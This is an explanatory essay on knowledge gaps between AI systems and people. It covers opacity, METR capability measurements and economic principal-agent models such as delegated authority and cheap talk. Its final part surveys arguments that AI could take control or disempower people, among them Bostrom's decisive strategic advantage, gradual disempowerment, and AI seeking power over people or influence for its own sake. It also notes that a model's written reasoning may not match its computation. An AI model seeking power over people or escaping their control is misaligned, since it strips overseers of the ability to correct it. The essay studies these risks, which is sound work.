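# Knowledge gaps between AI and people: power, and judging what one cannot understand

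## What separates AI systems from people, and what counts as understanding an output?

A knowledge gap is a difference in what two parties know that affects a decision between them. Surgeons, car mechanics and tax advisers know more than the people who pay them, and economists and political theorists have long studied the consequences. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now create such gaps too. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write mathematical proofs and research software, and other AI systems help to design proteins and computer chips. People who rely on these outputs often could not have produced them, and some outputs rest on reasoning that nobody can yet follow.

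A knowledge gap between AI and people raises the question of whether the side that knows more comes to control the side that knows less. It also raises the question of whether people can judge if an output is good when they do not understand how the system arrived at it.

Economists describe such relations as being between a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it and usually knows more about it. A patient is a principal, for example, and the doctor is an agent. AI developers also use "agent" to mean a program that works through a long task by itself, running code or searching the web. Such a program is usually an agent in the economists' sense too, as is the company that sells it, so a user may be dealing with two better-informed parties at once.

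### Four gaps

Sometimes a person lacks facts that someone else has, and disclosure would close all or most of the gap. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it would still have had to interpret it themselves.

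A capability gap is a difference in what two parties can do, whether or not either can explain it. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses the example of chess, where the best programs now easily beat the best people. A grandmaster who loses to such a program had all the facts, since the whole position was on the board.

The volume and speed of AI output can also create a gap, because people may be unable to review it all even when each item is easy to understand. The philosopher Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. A biologist who spent one minute on each prediction, day and night, would need about 380 years. Programming has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*,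 puts the computing bill for some AI researchers' coding agents at up to $23,000 a day, and these agents presumably write more code than the researcher can read. Checking a sample of the output or adding reviewers helps with this kind of gap.

A comprehension gap is one party's inability to follow the other's reasoning even when the other discloses all of it. Such a gap depends on the reader, since most people cannot follow a research paper in algebraic geometry but some thousands can. The harder case is reasoning that no person can follow. Chip design may already provide examples, since AI now helps arrange billions of transistors in ways that "even veteran engineers struggle to explain", according to *Post-Comprehensible AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

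There is no sharp line between an output people cannot understand and one that is too long for them to check. A proof of several million lines may consist of steps that a student could check one at a time, yet someone who spent a lifetime checking them might still not understand why the theorem is true. It is an open question whether people could, in principle, close such a gap with enough teaching or better tools.

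### The output, the reasoning and the system

A person who does not understand "what the AI did" may lack an understanding of the output, the reasoning behind it, or the system that produced it. The output is often easy to understand. A biologist can read a predicted protein structure, and mathematicians know what the Riemann hypothesis asserts, although nobody yet fully understands the AI-assisted proof of it from November 2026.

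A language model can write out its reasoning, but that text is also an output, and the computation that produced the answer may not have followed the steps it describes. A reader can therefore understand every step and still be wrong about how the model produced the answer.

The system is a network of billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts and no engineer writes by hand. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that leading AI researchers admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. Researchers disagree about how little they understand. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the apparent tangle inside these networks follows a logic that researchers have been misreading. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an early image-recognition model that seemed to respond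 at random to both cars and cats, but turned out to respond to a V shape common to both. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, also covers the sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. There is no agreed unit for such understanding, so Hilton's figure is more an indication of scale than a measurement.

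Philosophers call this condition opacity. Much of the later discussion starts from a definition Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, when writing about computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

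Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a date, so reasoning that is opaque to a user can be clear to a specialist, or to the same user in ten years. Someone can also know how a system is built and still find it opaque. Humphreys had in mind scientists who wrote every equation in their simulation but could not follow the millions of steps the computer took. The word "all" sets a very high standard, however. Most people don't know every relevant step inside a pocket calculator, and few of them worry about it.

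### Understanding, judging and verifying

Understanding a result means grasping why it holds well enough to explain it, apply it elsewhere and notice when it fails. Verifying an output means establishing that it meets a stated standard. Judging an output is less strict than either. It means forming a view, from the available evidence, on whether the output is good enough to act on.

Clinical trials have shown that lithium reduces relapses in bipolar disorder, so researchers have verified that it meets a standard, though they still disagree about how it affects mood. A patient who takes it has neither run a trial nor studied the chemistry. She judges the drug by her doctor's word and by how the last few months have gone. She may judge well, although people also feel better on sugar pills.

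A person can also understand something without having verified it. A pharmacologist who one day works out a drug's whole mechanism will still not know whether the tablets in a particular bottle contain the dose on the label. A laboratory test settles that, and the technician who runs it doesn't need to understand how the drug affects mood.

Understanding helps when circumstances change. Doctors know that the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium. From this they can predict that dehydration or certain blood-pressure tablets may raise lithium to a poisonous level, and they can warn a patient whose situation no trial covered. A doctor can understand one part of how a drug behaves without understanding another, and the part she understands may be the one that keeps the patient safe.

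Much trust in AI resembles a patient's trust in a doctor, but with a better record of past results to go on. Beisbart argues that AlphaFold 2's track record justifies believing that its next prediction will be true, or very nearly true. People can make that judgement from the many earlier predictions that scientists have compared with data, without understanding why the network gets protein shapes right.

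### How large the capability gap is

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known attempt to measure what AI systems can do in human terms. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over the tasks that a model completes half the time. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks, then ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model. In its simplest form the curve is

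p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, t the time a skilled person needs for the task, h the horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for ten hours, nor that it can be relied on for anything shorter. If a user wants 80% success, the horizon shrinks, and for a small β it shrinks a great deal.

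In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is a little over three working days, though Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and other press accounts describe it as about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

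These numbers are getting harder to produce. A test can rank models only if it contains tasks that some of them fail, and by January the suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR had also measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. As a result, the measurements became very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November suite has longer tasks, but its human times are still mostly estimates, as Faisal notes.

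*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a forum writer under the name ErnestScribbler (2026), suggests that the growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one human tester and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could become anything from about 12 to about 62 hours.

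Manheim describes a difficulty that more tasks and testers would not remove. Many tests score a model against answers that human experts have approved. That works while the model is worse than the experts, but once it is better, the tests start to count its best answers as mistakes. If a model finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one, the test counts the finding as an error, and it stays an error unless someone checks a year later which patients fell ill. Chess avoids this problem because programs can play each other and be scored by who wins, but most medical advice can't be scored that way.

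### Where the systems still fall short

Models have done less well on METR's tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. But METR has too few tasks of this sort to say much about the trend.

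Everyday work shows a similar unevenness. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. Udinmwen reports that two months later, OpenAI found that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. The September and November statements are consistent only if "well-defined" excludes many of the tasks in the November results.

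Others have found the same shortfall. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from Naam's method, since he derived the longer figures from a general index of model ability rather than from METR's direct measurements. Even a much smaller ratio would matter to anyone who uses a benchmark to forecast office work.

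This pattern is plausibly due to how easily answers can be checked. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Developers can therefore train a model by rewarding its correct attempts millions of times, which they cannot easily do for choosing a research direction. So far, AI systems have pulled furthest ahead in the fields where people are best able to check their work. This is somewhat reassuring, though people often rely on machines for that checking.

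### Dependence on insiders

VandeHei calls this condition "post-comprehensible AI". He says that fewer than a thousand people build the most advanced systems, which solve problems that only tens of thousands of people truly understand. He draws a political conclusion, arguing that everyone else increasingly depends on a small circle of insiders to tell them what is possible, what is dangerous and what comes next. His column is more an argument than research, and it gives no source for either number.

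His list of affected fields also treats several different gaps as one. In AI research, the gap is partly a lack of access, because companies keep their best models and data to themselves. A new protein may come from a process that nobody can follow, but researchers can still test in a laboratory whether it works as intended. People already struggled to understand quantum physics long before AI.

The claim about dependence holds despite these objections, but it needs one correction. The insiders mostly have facts and access, and much less often understanding. By VandeHei's own account, even the mathematician who obtained the Riemann proof does not fully understand how it works. An outsider who asks insiders whether a system is dangerous relies on people who have seen more of the evidence but may not understand the system either, and who may not be free to share what they saw, as METR was not.

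## How does knowing more give one side power over the other?

The sociologist Max Weber described a similar dependence on civil servants a century ago. In *Economy and Society* (1921–22), he argued that a fully developed civil service normally has great power over the politicians it serves. Whoever is formally in charge is "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert". Weber thought this was true of a parliament, a president or a king, and even of a whole people who could hold referendums and dismiss officials.

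Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in one sense the weakest master, because he learns about his country only from his officials. A king who governs alongside a parliament hears at least some public criticism, so he can control the experts better.

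Officials add to this advantage through secrecy. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some, but argued that officials defend it far beyond those fields. In his account, they resist a parliament's attempts to question interested parties and gain its own expertise because they prefer "a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament". The standard English version gives their motive as "a sure power instinct", while the translation in Harper's (2009), *Weber – 'Official Secrets' and Bureaucratic Warfare*, has "a pure lust for power". Weber's German word, *Machtinstinkt*, is closer to the first, and officials can protect their position by instinct without plotting to do so.

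Weber did not think that being needed was enough to give anyone power. He pointed out that slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power. Rulers could also resist their officials by replacing a difficult one with somebody waiting for promotion, or by setting up councils in which experts kept each other in check. And officials were themselves less informed when they dealt with private companies, which know their own business better because mistakes cost them money.

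Sager and Rosser (2021) explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that Weber's bureaucracy is an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model, and that critics have called it an inaccurate description of real administrations. The model also can't be used to work out how much control passes to the expert or how much the master loses as a result, but economists later built models that can.

### Formal and real authority

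Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) starts from Weber's observation. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may do what the top executives want, and the executives may approve whatever their divisions propose.

In the model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. At least one is so bad that anyone who hasn't investigated would rather do nothing than pick at random. The principal's best project earns her a profit of B. The agent has his favourite too, perhaps because it is less work or better for his career. If the principal carries out the agent's favourite, she can expect to earn αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their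 interests agree.

The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because αB is better than nothing. She could still refuse, but has no reason to. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E)e.

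If a manager is informed 90% of the time and an assistant half the time, the assistant has real authority in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of decisions. If the manager is informed only 5% of the time and the assistant 99%, the assistant's share rises to about 94%. The manager has the same title and right of veto in both cases.

Whether this is bad for the manager depends on α. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

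minus what it costs her to learn about the projects. Leaving out that cost, the two cases compare as follows.

| Agreement of interests (α) | Informed manager (E = 0.9, e = 0.5) | Uninformed manager (E = 0.05, e = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950B | 0.991B |
| 0.9 | 0.945B | 0.896B |
| 0.5 | 0.925B | 0.520B |
| 0.1 | 0.905B | 0.144B |

The informed manager loses less than 5% of B even when her assistant has quite different aims, so it hardly matters whom she hires, while the uninformed manager can lose most of B. But if α is above about 0.95, a manager does better with the expert she can't second-guess, and she also avoids the work of learning.

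Even in the worst row, the uninformed manager earns more than the 0.05B she would get with no assistant, though less than she could have earned if she knew more. This follows from the assumption that α is never negative.

E and e depend on how much effort each side chooses to put into learning. Being informed rather than uninformed is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. With α at 0.9, this is 0.55B when the agent is informed half the time, but only 0.11B when he is informed 99% of the time. The better informed the agent is, the less reason the principal has to keep up, so control can pass to him without anyone trying to take it. The agent also works harder when she overrules him less often, so Aghion and Tirole think some loss of control can be worth it. They show that the best-run organisation gives managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because an overloaded manager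 can't interfere too much.

Urgency has a similar effect. The less time a project has to make money, the less the principal checks before approving it, and if α is high enough she doesn't check at all. An agent might therefore submit a project late if he expects the principal would reject it after a proper check, so Aghion and Tirole suggest that a late proposal could be a warning sign.

The model also gives a reason for Weber's official secrecy. Suppose the agent has information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate. If she is informed, he gets only some fraction of the benefit he would have had from his favourite project. If she isn't, he gets the whole benefit whenever he is informed, which happens with probability e. He therefore gains from helping her only if that fraction is greater than e. The better informed he is, the less likely this is to hold, and an agent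 who is informed 99% of the time will help only if her choice gives him more than 99% of the benefit. An agent whom she can't overrule has no such reason for secrecy, and in the basic model he always gains when she knows more.

### Advice that cannot be checked

Aghion and Tirole's agent recommends a project, but many experts recommend an amount, such as how much to spend or how long to wait. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much such an expert can convey when any claim is equally easy to make and the listener can't check it. Economists call such claims "cheap talk".

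Suppose a homeowner asks a builder how much to spend on repairs to her house. The right amount is equally likely to be any figure from nothing to $100,000. The builder knows the right amount but wants her to spend $5,000 more. Call the right amount θ, the amount she spends a, and the builder's bias b, all in units of $100,000, so b is 0.05. In the standard version of the model, which Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) set out in *Noisy talk*, the homeowner's payoff is −(θ − a)² and the builder's is −(θ + b − a)². Only the builder knows θ, but both know everything else.

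Precise advice can't work here because the builder would exaggerate it. If the homeowner believed every figure, he would report $40,000 of damage as $45,000. She would learn to subtract $5,000, he would then add $10,000, and so on until the figures meant nothing. Vague advice can still work. If the builder can say only "a little", "some" or "a lot", he can exaggerate only by a whole category, which might make her spend more than even he wants.

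This limits how many categories there can be. The homeowner spends the amount at the midpoint of whichever category she hears. A builder whose true figure t lies on the border between two categories must be equally happy with either, so his ideal amount, t + b, must lie halfway between their midpoints. If the lower category has length L and the upper one length M, the midpoints are t − L/2 and t + M/2, and halfway between them is t + (M − L)/4. This equals t + b only if M = L + 4b, so each category must be 4b longer than the one below it.

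If there are N categories and the lowest has length L₁, together they fill the whole range when

NL₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L₁ must be greater than zero, so N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.05, that expression equals 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the builder can send at most three messages. He says "a little" for damage up to about $13,300, "some" for damage up to $46,700, and "a lot" for anything higher. The homeowner responds by spending about $6,700, $30,000 or $73,300, respectively. Low estimates are more precise because a builder who wants more work is more believable when he says there is little to do.

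In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), the builder's bias must be below 1/4 for two messages to be possible, below 1/12 for three and below 1/24 for four. At 1/4 or more, nothing he says can help, and the homeowner does best to spend $50,000 whatever she hears. Even when the bias is small, he may say nothing useful because she isn't listening. Crawford and Sobel showed that, on standard assumptions, both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of messages. One of their theorems was correct but had mistakes in its proof, which Kono and Kandori corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021).

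The homeowner could also let the builder decide, but the builder would then overspend by exactly b every time. The table compares this with the best possible advice, using the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

| Builder's bias | Most messages possible | Typical error if she acts on his advice | Error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (b = 0.01) | 7 | $5,700 | $1,000 |
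| $5,000 (b = 0.05) | 3 | $12,600 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 (b = 0.10) | 2 | $17,600 | $10,000 |
| $25,000 (b = 0.25) | 1 | $28,900 | $25,000 |
| $30,000 (b = 0.30) | 1 | $28,900 | $30,000 |

If the builder's bias is below about $29,000, the homeowner does better to let him decide than to take his advice and decide herself. A homeowner who believes whatever the builder says gets the same result, because he names the figure he wants and she spends it. When the bias is small, she does better than a shrewder neighbour who discounts everything he says. But she has to be right about the bias. If it is really $50,000, she overspends by that much each time and would have done better to ignore him.

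The builder doesn't gain from being the only one who knows, at least with a shrewd homeowner. She allows for his bias, so on average she spends the right amount and he gets no extra work. As Blume and colleagues note, his expected payoff is always hers minus b², where b is the size of his bias, so he loses as much as she does when his advice becomes vaguer. He would be better off if he could prove he was telling the truth.

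Giving the expert the decision looks less attractive if he still has to find out the facts. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to investigate. If he makes the decision, he learns only which choice is best for himself. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision-maker will discount such information, so in some cases he learns things that are equally useful to both. In those cases, asking for advice works better than handing over the decision.

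Other changes to the model allow more honest advice. Blume and colleagues found that a small risk of messages getting garbled usually helps, and that with such errors some information can get through at any bias below 1/2. The listener reacts less strongly to a low estimate that might be a mistake, which brings her closer to what the adviser wants and gives him less reason to exaggerate. The gain can be small, though. In their example with a bias of 0.1, the errors reduce her expected loss by about 3%.

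Repeated dealings help too. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that an adviser and a listener who are both patient can reach a compromise in which he tells the truth and she goes some way towards what he wants. In the most efficient of these compromises, the listener gets at least as much of the gain from honesty as the adviser does. Such a deal is easiest to keep up if she eventually finds out whether his advice was true. She doesn't find out when the advice is about a credence good, which is one whose quality the buyer can't assess even after using it.

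Evidence makes the biggest difference to how much power the expert has. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) contrasts cheap talk with models in which an expert can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose the builder can take photographs that prove how bad the damage is. A builder who finds a lot of damage will show them. The homeowner will then suspect that a builder who shows none found little, so one who found a moderate amount will show his too, and so on down to the builder who found nothing. She therefore learns how bad the damage is, whatever the builder found.

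That argument works only if she understands the photographs and knows that the builder could have taken them. It also fails if he might have a good reason for not showing them. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, readers could not infer that the evidence was bad, because companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. Kartik's own model is about a simpler obstacle to lying, which is that some people dislike it.

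### Paying for what the other side knows

An expert can also profit from knowing more, because the other side may have to pay him more than the work costs. Economists call the excess an information rent.

Suppose a repair is worth $10,000 to the homeowner. It will cost the builder $3,000 if the timbers are sound and $6,000 if they are rotten. Both are equally likely, and only the builder can tell whether the timbers are rotten. If the homeowner could also tell, and could set the price, she would pay him exactly his cost and gain $5,500 on average.

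Since she can't tell whether the timbers are sound or rotten, she might offer $6,000, which he will accept either way. If they are sound, he makes $3,000 just because he knows that and she doesn't. She could offer $3,000 instead, but if the timbers are rotten, he will refuse and she will get no repair.

She can do better by offering the builder a choice of two jobs and learning what he found from the one he picks. Suppose he could also do a basic repair, which is worth $6,500 to her and costs him $1,500 if the timbers are sound and $3,000 if they are rotten. She offers $3,000 for the basic repair and $4,500 for the full one. A builder who finds rotten timbers takes the basic job and breaks even. One who finds sound timbers makes $1,500 on either job, so he is willing to do the full one.

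| Arrangement | Her average gain | His average gain | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the cost | $5,500 | $0 | $0 |
| She offers $6,000 | $4,000 | $1,500 | $0 |
| She offers $3,000 | $3,500 | $0 | $2,000 |
| She offers a choice of two repairs | $4,500 | $750 | $250 |

The choice is her best option if she can't find out the state of the timbers, but she still pays the builder a rent when they are sound and gets a worse repair than would have been worthwhile when they are rotten. She can cut the rent further only by making the basic repair worse. An independent survey that revealed the state of the timbers would be worth up to $1,000 to her, and competition between builders would also reduce the rent.

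Payment can also bring the two sides' interests together. In an extension of their model, Aghion and Tirole let the principal pay the agent a bonus when her project makes a profit. If the bonus is worth at least as much to him as his own favourite project, he always recommends hers. She then doesn't need to know which project is best, but she must be able to measure the profit. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, which left its established businesses alone and paid their managers by results. Head office was much more involved in high-tech businesses such as aircraft engines, where results were harder to measure.

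### When a gap becomes power

In all these models, a knowledge gap harms the less informed side only if the two sides want different things and the less informed side can't check what the other tells it. The uninformed manager loses almost nothing when α is 1, the builder can simply say what he found when b is 0, and the information rent disappears when the homeowner can see the timbers herself. The size of the gap matters once interests differ, because it determines how many decisions the expert controls.

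A principal may not realize that she needs to check for options the agent left out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent may be able to prove exactly how much his project will earn the principal, and she will still accept it when a better one exists, because she knows nothing about the projects he didn't mention. A user who confirms that a piece of software passes every test is in the same position if a cheaper or safer design was available.

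Power is also different from harm. The uninformed manager with a perfectly loyal assistant has given up control of 94% of her decisions and is better off for it, at least as long as he stays loyal. A cheap-talk adviser may control very little yet leave both sides worse off, because nobody can believe him. These models measure only results, so they can't be used to judge whether control is objectionable even when it does no damage.

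### Assumptions that may fail for AI

Economists developed these models for companies and human experts, and researchers dispute what they imply for AI. One difficulty is that the models assume the principal knows how far the agent's interests agree with hers. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, but note that an employer could raise it through recruitment and training. AI developers also use training to try to make their systems' aims agree with people's, but they can't be sure how well it has worked. Suppose the uninformed manager believes α is 0.9 when it is −0.2. She accepts nearly everything the assistant proposes and ends up with about −0.14B, which is worse than having no assistant.

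An AI system may not have stable preferences, or may not pursue them as a self-interested adviser would. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) proposes testing this by giving language models a bias and comparing the number of distinct messages they send with Crawford and Sobel's limit for a self-interested adviser. A model that sends clearly more than the limit is more open than such an adviser would be. A model that sends fewer isn't necessarily dishonest, since self-interested advisers may also send fewer than the limit allows. The company that runs the model is a second agent with its own interests.

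Another assumption is that the principal could learn more if she made the effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she can get as close to certainty as she likes, but the closer she gets, the more effort it takes. With a comprehension gap, E might stay near zero however hard she tries. Her payoff is then about eαB, so with a highly capable agent it depends almost entirely on α. The homeowner knows that the answer lies between nothing and $100,000, and she understands each word the builder uses. Someone who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar kind of risk may not know the range of possible answers.

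The principal also designs the contract and can enforce it. Aghion and Tirole assume that many potential agents compete for the job, so she gets the arrangement that suits her best. Most people who use AI, by contrast, accept terms the company wrote. Bonuses work only if both sides can measure the results and the agent wants what the principal offers. An AI company wants money, but it is much less clear what one could offer a language model.

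Aghion and Tirole's main reason for leaving an agent alone is that he will otherwise put less effort into learning. If an AI system, unlike such an agent, works just as hard when its user overrules it, she can keep her veto without losing anything.

However, the veto only helps the principal if refusing would leave her better off than accepting. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she loses nothing by refusing every project, and the homeowner can always send the builder away. Weber's politicians could not run a country without officials, and a hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system may find the system just as hard to give up. If the principal would lose 0.3B by doing nothing, she will accept a proposal that she expects to lose her 0.2B. She may know that the agent's interests conflict with hers and still have no better choice.

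## Would people become the weaker side?

Some researchers think humanity could end up like that principal, relying on agents it needs but cannot judge. Their argument has four premises.

1. AI systems know or can do far more than people in areas that bring power, such as science, business, persuasion and war.
2. People depend on the systems and would lose a great deal by giving them up.
3. The systems bring about outcomes that people don't want.
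4. No outside check, such as a court or a rival AI system, stops them.

Each premise can be more or less true, and the conclusion is much weaker if any one of them fails. For example, a brilliant system with bad aims has little power over people who can switch it off and carry on as before.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the size of the gap as the main factor. He argues that an AI system that improved fast enough could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could take control of the world. It could do this even if people had not come to depend on it, and no rival would be strong enough to stop it.

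In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people living alongside more capable AI to gorillas living alongside people. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now depend on people for their survival. The comparison makes it plausible that a species can lose its security to a more capable one that means it no harm. It is less useful as a forecast, because people train AI systems and write the laws on their use, while gorillas had no say in what people would want.

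*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without any AI system seizing it. Economies and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states need people to function. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

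Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes that outcome more likely. Companies that profit from the change can also spend money to influence the politicians who might stop it.

People might not notice at first that they were losing power, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. They can buy twice as much as before, but most of the economy no longer responds to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford basic necessities.

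Most of this argument is about a capability gap. People could understand every AI system perfectly and still lose influence because nobody needed their work. A comprehension gap would make things worse, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast and complex for people to oversee. Weber pointed out that slaves had no power although the economy depended on them, which is a difficulty for this argument. Kulveit and colleagues do note that even brutal societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. That suggests being needed protects people's survival better than it protects their influence.

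The sociological objection is that people fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects protest, political conflict and reversals, some of them before the most advanced systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that each attempt to resist would meet pressure from elsewhere, as when companies lobby against a law that protects jobs. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But conflict could also go badly, and people can stop a change only if they notice it while they still have the means to do so.

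### Power to and power over

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that people wouldn't necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it, because "power" has two meanings. Power *to* is the capacity to do things. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. If one side has power over another, the other is subject to it, but both sides can gain power to do things at the same time. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients become healthier.

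The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. That is a reason to seek power *to* achieve goals, and it doesn't follow that people will lose control. That conclusion requires a further step, and Bales considers two candidates.

One argument is that AI systems might want power over people in order to use their labour or stop them interfering. This applies only to systems of middling ability. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one wouldn't need their labour or be threatened by their interference. Bales calls the range between the two a "Goldilocks zone" and thinks it may not exist. Even a system in that range would have reason to seize power only if force worked better than trade. Attacking people would risk retaliation, perhaps by people allied with other AI systems, while trade could provide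 the same labour at less risk. Trade can also give one side power over the other, as critics of international lenders have long said, but it is harder to argue that trade would disempower people.

The other possibility is that AI systems use up what people need. This is closer to what happened to gorillas. People cleared their forests for the land and had no reason to give them orders. AI systems could do the same even if they had nothing to gain or fear from people.

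Bales also distinguishes three harms people might suffer. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent life from day to day. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over the future of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. In Bales's example, they keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

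How much people lose depends heavily on the systems' goals. A system that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, indefinitely, can always use more. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop such open-ended goals, and considers the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

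Bales's doubts apply more to Bostrom than to Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that many systems with modest goals might together push people aside without any of them aiming to, but he leaves this out of his analysis. Gradual disempowerment is such a case.

### Are cleverer agents worse for the people they serve?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people might slowly lose control. He observed that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A program built to get Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the society he wants. AI makes measurable goals easier to pursue, so companies might raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might reduce complaints without reducing crime. Some AI systems might also come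 to seek influence for its own sake.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that research on principals and agents gives no support for such a disaster. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) lists the factors this research has found to make agents harder to manage, which include hidden information, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with each other, but not intelligence. In the models, agents usually reason perfectly, which makes them in effect infinitely clever, yet the losses they cause are still modest. Hanson expects losses to grow roughly in line with benefits. If AI doubles what people get done, they might lose twice as much to imperfect agents and still be about twice as well off.

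Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who has to choose advisers. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows when he is right. This example compares two agents, one informed half the time and the other 99% of the time, each working for a principal who is informed only 5% of the time. As before, B is what the principal's best project would earn her, and α is how far the two sides' interests agree.

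| Interests | Less informed agent | Better informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Partly agree (α = 0.5) | 0.288B | 0.520B |
| Conflict (α = −0.2), and she refuses his proposals | 0.050B | 0.050B |
| Conflict (α = −0.2), but she trusts him | −0.045B | −0.138B |

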